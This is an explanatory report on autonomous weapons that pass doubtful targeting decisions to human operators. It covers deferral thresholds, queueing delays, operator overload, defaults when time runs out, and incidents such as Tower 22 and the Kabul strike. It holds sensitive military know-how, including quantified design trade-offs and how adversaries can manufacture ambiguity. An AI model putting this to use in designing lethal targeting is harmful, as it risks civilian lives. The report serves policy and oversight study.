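# Costs of Deferring Weapon Decisions to Humans: Delay, Overload and Reflexive Approval

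## What it means for a weapon system to defer to a human

Some weapon systems can detect, classify and attack an aircraft, a vehicle or a person with little human help. Designers who do not want such a system to act on a doubtful classification can build it to defer, which means passing that decision to a human operator, who approves or refuses the attack. The main appeal of deferral is that it keeps a person in charge of the hard cases, but its costs tend to grow with the number of cases the system passes on.

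For example, an air-defence battery might be guarding an airfield near a border when its radar picks up an aircraft 120 km away, flying towards the airfield at 900 km/h. The aircraft does not answer the coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically. It is slightly off the airliner route, and its height and speed would suit either an airliner or a bomber. The battery's software estimates a 60% probability that this contact (a detected object or person that might be a target) is hostile. It displays the track and prompts the operator for a decision.

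The software could attack, decline to attack or defer, and it deferred. Attacking would kill everyone on board if the aircraft is an airliner, and declining would let the bombs fall on the airfield if it is a bomber. Deferral looks like the safe option because it seems to avoid both errors. The operator may have information that the software lacks, such as a civil flight's report of a radio fault, and can telephone an air traffic controller to check. Unlike the software, the operator also has legal duties and a place in a chain of command. And the battery has not yet done anything irreversible.

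The aircraft, however, covers 15 km every minute. Deferral only postpones the choice between attacking and not attacking, and if the operator does not answer in time, the system's default setting determines whether it attacks. Deferring is therefore better than letting the system decide only if the operator is more accurate by enough to outweigh the delay.

### Forms of human control

Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort them by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Research on automation makes a related distinction between management by consent, in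 which the system acts only after a human approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a human vetoes in time. If the operator is distracted or has lost the radio link, a weapon managed by exception still fires, while one managed by consent does not.

These labels describe how a military uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, has been able since the early 1990s to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters without anyone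 choosing each one.

A system that defers selectively attacks or holds fire by itself when its uncertainty is low, and refers the decision to the operator only when its uncertainty exceeds a set level, called the deferral threshold. Selective deferral does not exactly fit any of the forms above.

| Arrangement | What the operator decides | What happens if the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
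| Management by consent (in the loop) | Every proposed attack | No attack |
| Management by exception (on the loop) | Whether to veto an attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | No individual attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Selective deferral | Only the cases above the threshold | Depends on the default setting |

Selective deferral gives the operator fewer but harder cases than human approval of every target does. The machine also determines which cases the operator sees, so an error it makes with confidence never reaches the operator.

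How safe it is for a weapon system to defer to a human only when its confidence is low depends on how often strong evidence is misleading, as it sometimes is in combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A machine with the same agreeing inputs would probably have had high confidence, so a system that defers only when confidence is low would have fired without human approval. A rule requiring human approval for every target would have sent the decision to a person, but here a person did decide and still got it wrong. Ramos thinks software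 that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision.

As far as the public record goes, fielded systems mostly rely on human approval or veto rather than selective deferral. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that US targeting doctrine revised that April describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders have few means of checking the department's account. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomy policy to specific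 weapons. Most evidence on the drawbacks of deferral therefore comes from military systems in which people approve or veto every engagement, and from civilian work, such as reading medical scans, in which software passes doubtful cases to people. Neither is quite the same as a weapon that defers selectively.

### What the operator has to judge

An operator who is asked to approve an attack has to answer several questions. One is what the contact is, e.g. an airliner, a friendly transport or a bomber. Another is whether it is a lawful target. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy air force plane that serves as a flying ambulance may fail that test. The operator also has to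 consider civilian harm, because the law forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this rule.) The right decision about a bomber can therefore depend on whether it is over open country or over a town, where falling wreckage could kill civilians.

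Sensors help most with identifying a target. The rest of the decision depends more on context and on what people are trying to do. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may be workable at high altitude or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse the sensors, but not in close combat on the ground. Air defence is arguably harder than this suggests. The aircraft in the example is alone in an empty sky and radar tracks it well, but radar cannot measure who is on board or why they are not answering.

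### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense issued the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January of that year. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. What follows is based on the 2023 text, although an update may already have replaced parts of it.

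The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a weapon may act on its own once a person has judged the conditions it will face and chosen to use it. The directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that that phrase did not appear in Defense Department policy, and the 2023 directive does not use it either. So when officials promise a human in the loop, they are describing a practice that the directive would allow them to change. At UN talks in Geneva that ended in March 2026, several states pressed for binding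 language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The directive provides for deferral without using that name. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement (declining) or "obtain additional operator input before continuing" (deferring). The directive leaves that choice to the designer. This requirement does not cover every kind of doubt. A weapon that is within its assigned area and time limit but cannot determine whether the truck ahead is an ambulance does not clearly fall under the clause, unless its commander's intentions covered such a case.

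The directive also treats declining to engage as having drawbacks. The Department of Defense specifies in its definition of failure that minimising the risk of unintended engagements does not mean "never engaging targets". A system that refused every unclear case would be of little use to the airfield.

The directive's categories correspond roughly to those of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. By these definitions, a weapon that attacks on its own in clear cases and defers the unclear ones to a human is autonomous, however many cases it defers, because some of its attacks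 need no further human input. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses, but such a weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three before fielding.

The directive exempts much of air defence from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods) and select only equipment as targets. Operators have the least time per case under these same conditions. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per operator.

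### A running example

Those two quantities largely determine the drawbacks of deferral. The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real battery. Suppose that an average of 60 contacts an hour come within range of the battery. A single operator handles every case the software defers, taking two minutes on average for each. The decision window, the time within which an answer can still affect the engagement, is five minutes from the moment of deferral. At the end of that window, the aircraft from the opening case, first seen at 120 km, is 45 km from the airfield, and an interceptor launched any later would meet it too close to the base. If the window closes without an answer, the battery does not attack.

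At an average of two minutes per case, an operator working without pause could decide 30 cases an hour. If the software deferred all 60 contacts each hour, they would take 120 minutes to decide, which would fully occupy two operators. Selective deferral reduces this workload. At a deferral rate (the share of contacts that the software passes on) of 10%, the operator receives six cases an hour and spends 12 minutes on them. At 40%, the operator receives 24 cases and spends 48 minutes on them. To be decided before the window closes, a case that needs the average two minutes must get the operator's full attention within three minutes.

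Deferring to a human has four drawbacks. It takes time, during which the target moves and the danger changes. It strains the operator, whose judgment may get worse as cases pile up. It can lead to reflexive approval, in which the operator approves without an examination that could have led to refusal. This can result from haste, habit or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. And if the attack proves to be a mistake, the operator may be blamed despite having had little control over it, a position known in the literature as a "moral crumple zone".

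## How the deferral threshold sets the number of cases sent to the operator

The deferral threshold largely determines how many cases reach the operator. A stricter threshold gives the software fewer chances to make mistakes but sends the operator more cases. The size of the increase depends on how well the software distinguishes lawful targets from protected contacts, which it must not attack, such as airliners.

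### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferring comes from early research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a classifier to trade errors against rejections, which are cases it declines to classify. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. The classifier rejects a case when its probability of error, multiplied by the penalty for an error, exceeds the penalty for a rejection.

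In the opening case, the software estimated a 60% probability that the aircraft was hostile, so treating it as hostile carried a 40% chance of error. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and asking the operator as a loss of 1, deciding alone has an expected loss of 4 (0.4 × 10), so the software defers. It would decide alone only if its probability of error were below 10%.

A mistaken attack and a missed target rarely do equal harm, so each usually needs its own threshold. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) worked through such a case in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assigned a penalty of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. A prediction of "safe" therefore goes to review if its probability of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only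 if it exceeds 33%. When they raised the penalty for a miss from 1 unit to 500, the share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% to 44%, although the predictor stayed the same. A commander who wants above all to avoid hitting an airliner would likewise send the operator more cases.

### Deferral rates in the running example

Suppose the battery's software combines all its sensor data on a contact into one score. The scores of protected contacts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 0, and those of lawful targets follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The software's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, which here is 2. Suppose also that half of the contacts are lawful targets and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

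With a single cut at 1, the software attacks every contact that scores higher and holds fire on the rest. It attacks 16% of protected contacts and spares 16% of lawful targets. To reduce these errors, the designer can replace the cut with a band. The software holds fire below the band, attacks above it and defers the contacts inside it to the operator. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar arrangement for mammograms, in which an algorithm classifies the scans it is certain about and refers the others to a radiologist.

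| Scores deferred | Software's own errors, each way | Share of contacts deferred | Cases an hour | Operator's minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut at 1) | 16% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.7% | 24% | 14.5 | 29 |
| −0.05 to 2.05 | 2.0% | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| −0.33 to 2.33 | 1.0% | 62% | 37 | 74 |

An error rate of 1% (the last row) requires deferring more cases than a single operator's limit of 30 an hour. Each further reduction in the error rate also takes more deferred cases per error prevented. Deferring the first 14.5 cases an hour prevents 5.5 software errors, or one for every 2.6 cases. Going from 2% to 1% takes about 12 extra cases for each error prevented.

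*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports similar results for a real biomedical classifier with an error rate of 16.8%. Its error rate on the remaining cases was 6.9% after it deferred 34.5% of cases and 3.9% after it deferred 50%. The battery's software would have error rates of 6.6% and 4.0% on the cases it still decides.

Chow's rule produces the band from 0.5 to 1.5 if an error is a little under four times as bad as asking the operator, and the 1% band if it is about 15 times as bad. Shooting down an airliner is surely more than 15 times as bad as a two-minute interruption. At a ratio of 1,000, the rule would defer 99% of contacts, so a human would approve nearly everything. Realistic weights therefore give a threshold that sends one operator more cases than they can handle.

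Designers can instead start from how many cases the operator can handle. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), a study sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, sets a limit on human review and then searches for the pair of thresholds that performs best within it. Its simulations show the same diminishing returns as the table, and a classifier whose scores are less confident needs much more review to reach the same accuracy. The study assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

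The software would have classified many of the deferred cases correctly. The single cut at 1 is right for 62% of the contacts that score between 0.5 and 1.5. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks its cases perfectly and so defers only those it would get wrong. An ideal version of the battery's software would defer 16% of contacts, fewer than ten an hour, and make no errors on the rest. Real classifiers fall short partly because they rank cases badly, which better software can improve, and partly because some cases are ambiguous on the available evidence. In the example, the whole shortfall comes from ambiguity, because the two distributions overlap and only further evidence, such as data from another sensor, would separate them.

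### Allowing for the operator's errors

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, however good or bad the human is at that kind of case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the software also learns where the human is strong or weak. They give the example of a program that is poor at detecting a form of melanoma without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. They proved that learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule when the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

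Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert has no drawback, the software should defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than its own best guess. They also showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the best rule is then no longer to defer wherever the software is most uncertain.

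Suppose the operator gets 84% of cases right regardless of the software's score, which matches the software's overall accuracy with a single cut. Mozannar and Sontag's rule then defers the contacts on which the software is less than 84% sure. These score between 0.17 and 1.83 and make up 40% of contacts, or 24 an hour. Total errors, including the operator's, fall from 16% to 9.7%. Widening the band until the software's own errors are down to 1% defers 37 cases an hour and raises total errors to 10.8%, because the operator then decides many cases on which the software is more reliable. The wider band would therefore be a mistake even if the battery had a second operator to share the cases.

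Yu and colleagues state that deferring a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. The operator therefore has to be right more than 62% of the time for the band from 0.5 to 1.5, and more than 76% for the widest band in the table. In the river study, the reviewer had to be right more than 93% of the time, because the program was already right about most of the days it sent for review.

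Chow's rule sometimes does better than learned rules. In the river study, it cost 0.42 units a day, while two versions of learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31, although Yu and colleagues had adapted both versions to a predictor that was already trained. Learning to defer also requires records of how the expert decided similar cases and of the correct answers. Militaries could collect these in exercises, but in combat they may never find out what a contact was.

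Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method adjusts deferral to the expert's recent record, and it outperformed a fixed rule in tests with simulated experts. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that accuracy can also depend on the mix of cases the software defers. A threshold could in principle respond to the operator's backlog as well.

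### What raises the deferral rate in combat

The rates above assume that the software is well calibrated, so that, for example, 60% of the contacts to which it assigns a 60% probability really are hostile. Suppose it is underconfident and reports the square root of the true odds, giving 3 to 1 for a contact whose true odds are 9 to 1. A threshold meant to defer scores between 0.5 and 1.5 would then defer scores between 0 and 2, which is 48% of contacts, or 29 an hour, twice the intended load. Overconfident software that reported the square of the true odds would defer only 12%, but its own errors would rise from 6.7% to 11%, and the operator would see none of them.

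Engineers can correct a consistent bias of this kind by recalibrating the software, which restores the intended number of deferred cases. But Rabanser and Papernot show that common recalibration methods barely change how a classifier ranks its cases, so at a given deferral rate the operator gets nearly the same cases as before. If the errors in the probabilities are less regular, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class.

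Unfamiliar conditions are harder to correct for. The training data may lack the terrain, damage and equipment found in combat, and public research on radar images suggests that accuracy can then fall sharply. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart. It was 97% accurate on new images from the scenes in its training data and 23% accurate in other scenes. Part of the drop came from the network's reliance on the background. When Shaya blanked out the surroundings in both training and testing, accuracy in the other scenes rose to 31%. In another test, the training data included images from the tested viewing angle for most vehicles but not for a few. The network mostly mistook those few for vehicles it had seen from that angle.

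The software's uncertainty often does not rise in step with its errors. If it did, the operator would receive a flood of cases. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measures of uncertainty could single out a type of ship left out of the training data. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the classifier's own confidence scored 43% for tankers in one dataset, even with the best of six models, while the distance from the training images scored up to 88%. For tankers in a second dataset, the distance measure did no better than chance.

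In the river study, the predictor was wrong on 34% to 83% of days when applied to ten other monitoring stations. Chow's rule, which relied on the predictor's own confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days for review, while a separate check for unfamiliar data sent every day at every station. A weapon moved to a new theatre could likewise overwhelm its operator or make confident mistakes that the operator never sees. No method can rule out both failures for every possible change in conditions. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee requires either assumptions about how conditions will change or a willingness not to act in some cases.

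An enemy can also create ambiguity on purpose, for instance by flying bombers along airliner routes. If this moves the centre of the bombers' scores from 2 to 1, software that defers scores between 0.5 and 1.5 will defer 38% of the bombers instead of 24%, and wrongly hold fire on 31% of them instead of 6.7%. The deferral rate across all contacts rises to 31%. If the attack also doubles the traffic to 120 contacts an hour, the operator receives more than 37 cases an hour, compared with 14.5 on a quiet day at the same threshold. To keep its errors at 1% with d′ down to 1, the software would have to defer 90% of contacts, which is 54 an hour even without extra traffic.

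The size of this effect in real combat is uncertain, but researchers recognise the threat. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the things a radar recognition system must withstand. Work on protecting the deferral rule itself is recent, and *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes itself as the first study of the problem.

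### Whether the operator finds the same cases hard

The total error rate of 9.7% depends on the operator being right 84% of the time even on the cases that the software finds hardest. At the other extreme, an operator who has only the software's score to go on would do no better than the single cut. Total errors would stay at 16%, even though the operator would spend 29 minutes of each hour on deferred cases with the band from 0.5 to 1.5. The evidence on which of these is closer to the truth comes from civilian tasks and is mixed.

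Results are more encouraging for photographs of everyday objects and animals. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared three sets of human labels with 13 machine classifiers. Every machine was more accurate overall, but people did better than the machines on images where the machines had low confidence. Human accuracy hardly varied with machine confidence, with a slope of 0.11 against 1.00 for the machines. Careless labelling may partly explain this, since it would spread human errors over easy images too. And both people and machines did worse on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about more.

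Deferral helped much less on text questions about subjects such as science, factual research and detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where the model was least confident, the model was right 38% of the time and people were right 28% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all questions. Sending questions to people based on confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

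The two results are compatible, since almost anyone can recognise a frog but few people can answer a graduate-level science question. A human who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful if they are right in the cases where the machine is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that, on seven of eight datasets, groups of people corrected more of the errors of one AI model, Sonnet, than a second model, Gemini, did, although the people were less accurate overall than either model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when human and AI errors are negatively correlated, meaning each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

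The battery operator's accuracy on deferred cases depends mostly on what the operator can find out that the software cannot. A call to the air traffic controller can produce evidence independent of the radar score. An operator with time only to look at the same track on a screen will probably find it as ambiguous as the software did. If the operator's accuracy is 70% instead of 84%, the best deferral band shrinks to 20% of contacts, about 12 an hour, and total errors fall only from 16% to 14%.

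## Waiting for an answer: queues, deadlines and missed engagements

The error rates so far hold only if the operator answers every deferred case in time. But an operator can examine only one contact at a time, so deferred cases form a queue, and some reach the front after their decision window has closed. Counting late answers changes which deferral threshold is best. In the running example, deferring 40% of contacts gave the lowest total error when late answers were ignored, but with a five-minute window it can do worse than never deferring.

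### Where the time goes

A deferral takes time at five points. The system sends the request; the request waits in line; the operator re-establishes where the contact is, what it has been doing and what else is nearby; the operator decides; and the answer travels back to the weapon. If the operator sits at the battery's own console, sending and returning take almost no time. A drone on a jammed radio link may lose minutes, or get no answer at all. According to Iran's own investigation, one of its air-defence crews had received no answer before it shot down Flight PS752, an airliner, in 2020.

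Public figures for the whole delay come from human approval chains, not from machines that defer to humans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a B-52 strike in Afghanistan that took 19 minutes, partly because a controller on the ground could see the target clearly and already had authority to release strikes of that kind in the area. Most strikes took much longer. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, where more than a dozen nations voted on what to bomb, approving a fixed target took an average of 14 days. An article in Armed Forces Journal attributes lost chances to attack fleeting targets in Afghanistan to a "target-approval bottleneck" at US Central Command. These chains involved several layers of command and sometimes consultation with governments, so their delays are a poor guide to how long one operator at a console would take.

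### How the queue grows

The standard model of such a queue has one server, here the operator, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the operator can finish them at an average rate μ. The gaps between arrivals and the handling times both follow an exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are very long. As long as λ is below μ, the queue settles into a steady state:

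- utilisation (the share of time the operator is busy): ρ = λ/μ
- mean wait in line: ρ/(μ − λ)
- mean time to an answer, including the examination: 1/(μ − λ)
- share of answers that take longer than a time t: e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For the battery, μ is 30 cases an hour, and deferring cases with scores between 0.5 and 1.5 makes λ 14.5 cases an hour. The mean time to an answer is then 1/15.5 of an hour, or 3.9 minutes. The share of answers that miss the five-minute window (1/12 of an hour) is e^(−15.5/12), or 27%.

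| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait in line | Mean time to an answer | Answers that miss the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0.5 min | 2.5 min | 14% |
| 14.5 | 48% | 1.9 min | 3.9 min | 27% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 min | 10 min | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 min | 60 min | 92% |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

When arrivals rise from 14.5 to 24 cases an hour, the operator's work rises by two-thirds but the wait in line more than quadruples. A queue shortens only when the operator finishes cases faster than new ones come in, and an operator who is busy 80% of the time has little spare time to catch up. In the opening case, the aircraft is eight minutes' flight from the airfield. At 14.5 cases an hour, the average answer comes when the aircraft is 62 km away, but at 24 it comes two minutes after the aircraft has flown over the runway.

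A delay that occupies the operator makes more answers late than an equal delay in transmission. If messages took a total of 30 seconds to travel to the operator and back, the share of late answers at 14.5 cases an hour would rise from 27% to 31%. If the operator instead needed an extra 30 seconds per case to get reoriented, the share would rise to 45%, because the extra time on each case also delays the cases waiting behind it. At 24 cases an hour, those extra 30 seconds per case would use up the operator's remaining free time, and the queue would grow without limit.

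In 2025, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler applied the same formulas to remote pilots in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. They used recordings of 1,075 radio calls from an earlier experiment in which pilots managed four or 12 simulated air taxis. The average call took about 14 seconds. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour missions for each fleet size from four to 12. As the fleet tripled, the pilot's utilisation rose from 28% to 80%, and the mean wait in line rose almost tenfold, from 5.8 to 56 seconds. In one example run with 12 aircraft, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

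Saephan and Sadler describe this as a best case, because their simulated pilot switches between calls instantly. At 12 aircraft, a switching time of about three and a half seconds per call would bring utilisation to 100%. They also warn that real tasks are unlikely to meet all the model's assumptions. Some departures from those assumptions would help the battery. If every case took exactly two minutes, for example, the mean wait in line would halve. But raids bring contacts in clusters, which lengthens the wait. The NASA simulations show the effect of clustering on a small scale. Among the example missions with the same number of aircraft, the least busy often had longer peak queues than the typical ones, because its calls came bunched together.

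### When the operator loses track

The formulas also assume that operators start on a waiting case as soon as they finish the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested how far people fall short of this. Twelve participants, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of decision support, with three people assigned to each version. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

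Operators took 82 seconds on average to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. A drone waited 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another one, but 264 seconds, or nearly four and a half minutes, if the operator had not realised that it needed attention. A lapse that long would use up almost the whole window in the battery. Cummings and Mitchell attribute such lapses to lost situation awareness (the operator's up-to-date understanding of what is happening). The lapses accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

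Cummings and Mitchell used these waits to correct an existing formula for how many vehicles one person can control. The formula divides the time a vehicle can run unattended by the time it needs from the operator, and adds one. If each drone runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can control six. The corrected formula adds waiting time to the two minutes, so a three-minute wait would cut the number to three. With the waits measured in the busier session, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support.

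The 36% fall occurred under management by exception, in which the operator had 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. This removed much of the routine work, but operators still lost track of drones that needed attention. Another version highlighted future bottlenecks and recommended changes to the schedule. In the busy session, its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues formed.

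Three people per version is too few for precise estimates, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against applying the results to other settings. Their drones also differ from a weapon that defers, because operators often had to discover for themselves that a drone was in trouble, whereas a deferral comes with a prompt. A good prompt should shorten the longest of these waits, but it cannot shorten the time the operator needs to understand the situation again. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that time separately, because mouse clicks do not show when a person has understood a situation.

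### What happens when the window closes

When the operator doesn't answer in time, the system applies its default. Suppose the battery defers 24 cases an hour and the operator works through them in order. Between 14 and 15 of them wait more than five minutes each hour, and about half of those are lawful targets. The default determines whether the system misses these lawful targets or attacks the others.

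| Default when the window closes | Lawful targets that escape, per hour | Protected contacts attacked, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 7.3 | 0 |
| Attack | 0 | 7.3 |
| Follow the software's best guess | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Without late answers, the wider band would have a lower total error rate than the narrower one, at 9.7% of contacts against 10.5%. Late answers reverse that order when the system holds fire by default. The wider band, which refers 24 cases an hour, then has an error rate of 18%, compared with 13% for the narrower band, which refers 14.5. The rate is 16% if the software decides everything alone.

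Some windows are missed because the operator in this calculation finishes every case, even when the answer is too late to use. If the software instead dropped each case when its window closed, the share of missed windows would fall from 61% to 24% at 24 cases an hour, and from 27% to 16% at 14.5. Total errors would be 13% and 12% respectively, so the narrower band would still be slightly better. Dropping lapsed cases also stops the queue from growing without limit. At 37 cases an hour, the load for a 1% error rate, the operator would answer 65% of cases and the default would apply to the other 35%.

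A designer who lets the software defer late is therefore choosing the default for most of those cases, even if nobody has said so. Suppose the radar first detects an aircraft at 60 km instead of 120 km. The aircraft will reach 45 km in one minute, and at 14.5 cases an hour the operator has a 23% chance of answering in that time. In the other 77% of cases, the system applies the default even though the screen shows a request for human judgment.

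The right default depends on how likely the aircraft is to be hostile and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. At a 60% probability that it is hostile, holding fire is the better default if a mistaken attack is more than one and a half times (60/40) as bad as a missed bomber. It probably is when the mistaken attack would hit an airliner full of passengers and the missed bomber would hit a warned and sheltered airfield. Where it applies, the deferral clause in the Pentagon's directive also makes holding fire the default, since the weapon must stop or wait for the operator. Under management by exception, the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, and a short veto period then leaves little of the human check. If the battery gave its operator the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell used, an operator with 14.5 cases an hour would finish examining only 12% of the proposed attacks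 before they went ahead.

Holding fire can also kill people. On 28 January 2024, a radar at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, picked up an unknown object approaching. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation, the watch team was following a friendly drone as it came in to land, and nobody assessed the object as a threat. Four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Warnings of an attack had reached the base about 90 minutes earlier. The radars could not tell whether an object was a drone, so no machine had deferred a decision to the crew, and the base could disable or divert drones only by electronic means. A quicker decision would have mattered most because the crew could have warned people to take cover. The case still shows that four minutes can be too short when a crew is looking elsewhere,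 and that the default was to do nothing.

A late answer can also do harm if the weapon still acts on it. The operator approves an attack based on what the sensors showed when the examination began, and by the time the weapon fires, a vehicle may have stopped beside a house or a person may have walked up to it. The Air Force's inspector general blamed a series of errors for a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that one error was the failure to notice a child right before the strike. Because this was a failure of observation in a strike that people planned and approved, it is only suggestive about delay, but it shows how much can depend on the last moments before a weapon is released. An approval should therefore lapse after a set time or when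 the scene changes, though each lapsed approval sends the case back to the queue.

### Deferring less as the queue grows

Chow's fixed penalty for each deferral makes sense if human attention is always available at the same price, but an extra case costs more when others are waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, built this into the deferral rule, with services such as fraud detection and content moderation in mind. In their model the software should send a case to a human when

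c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)].

The left side is the expected loss if the software decides a case with risk score s, given its current reliability state, θ. On the right, c_h is the fixed cost of a human review. V(q, θ) is the total expected future loss when q cases are with the reviewers, so the bracket is the future loss added by one more case in the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. Without this term, the formula is Chow's rule.

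The bracket grows with the backlog. If the operator is idle, a new case delays only the cases that arrive while the operator examines it. If six cases are already waiting, the new case delays every case that arrives before the line clears. Wang and Rachev conclude that the risk threshold for deferral should never fall as the queue lengthens. Under this rule, the busier the reviewers are, the riskier a case has to be before the software sends it to them, so the software decides some cases alone that it would have deferred on a quiet day.

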